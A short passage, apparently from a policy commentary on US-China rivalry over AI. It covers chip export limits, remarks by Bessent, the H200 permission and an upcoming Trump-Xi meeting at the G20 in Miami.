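Washington's actions have been less reassuring than its words. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Mueller warns that when a government's actions and words conflict, its rivals will believe the actions.

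Around 1900, Britain improved its relations with the United States by conceding things Americans wanted. Neither Washington nor Beijing has made a comparable concession over AI. The closest is Washington's decision to let Chinese companies buy the H200 chip, but they have made little use of that permission. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.
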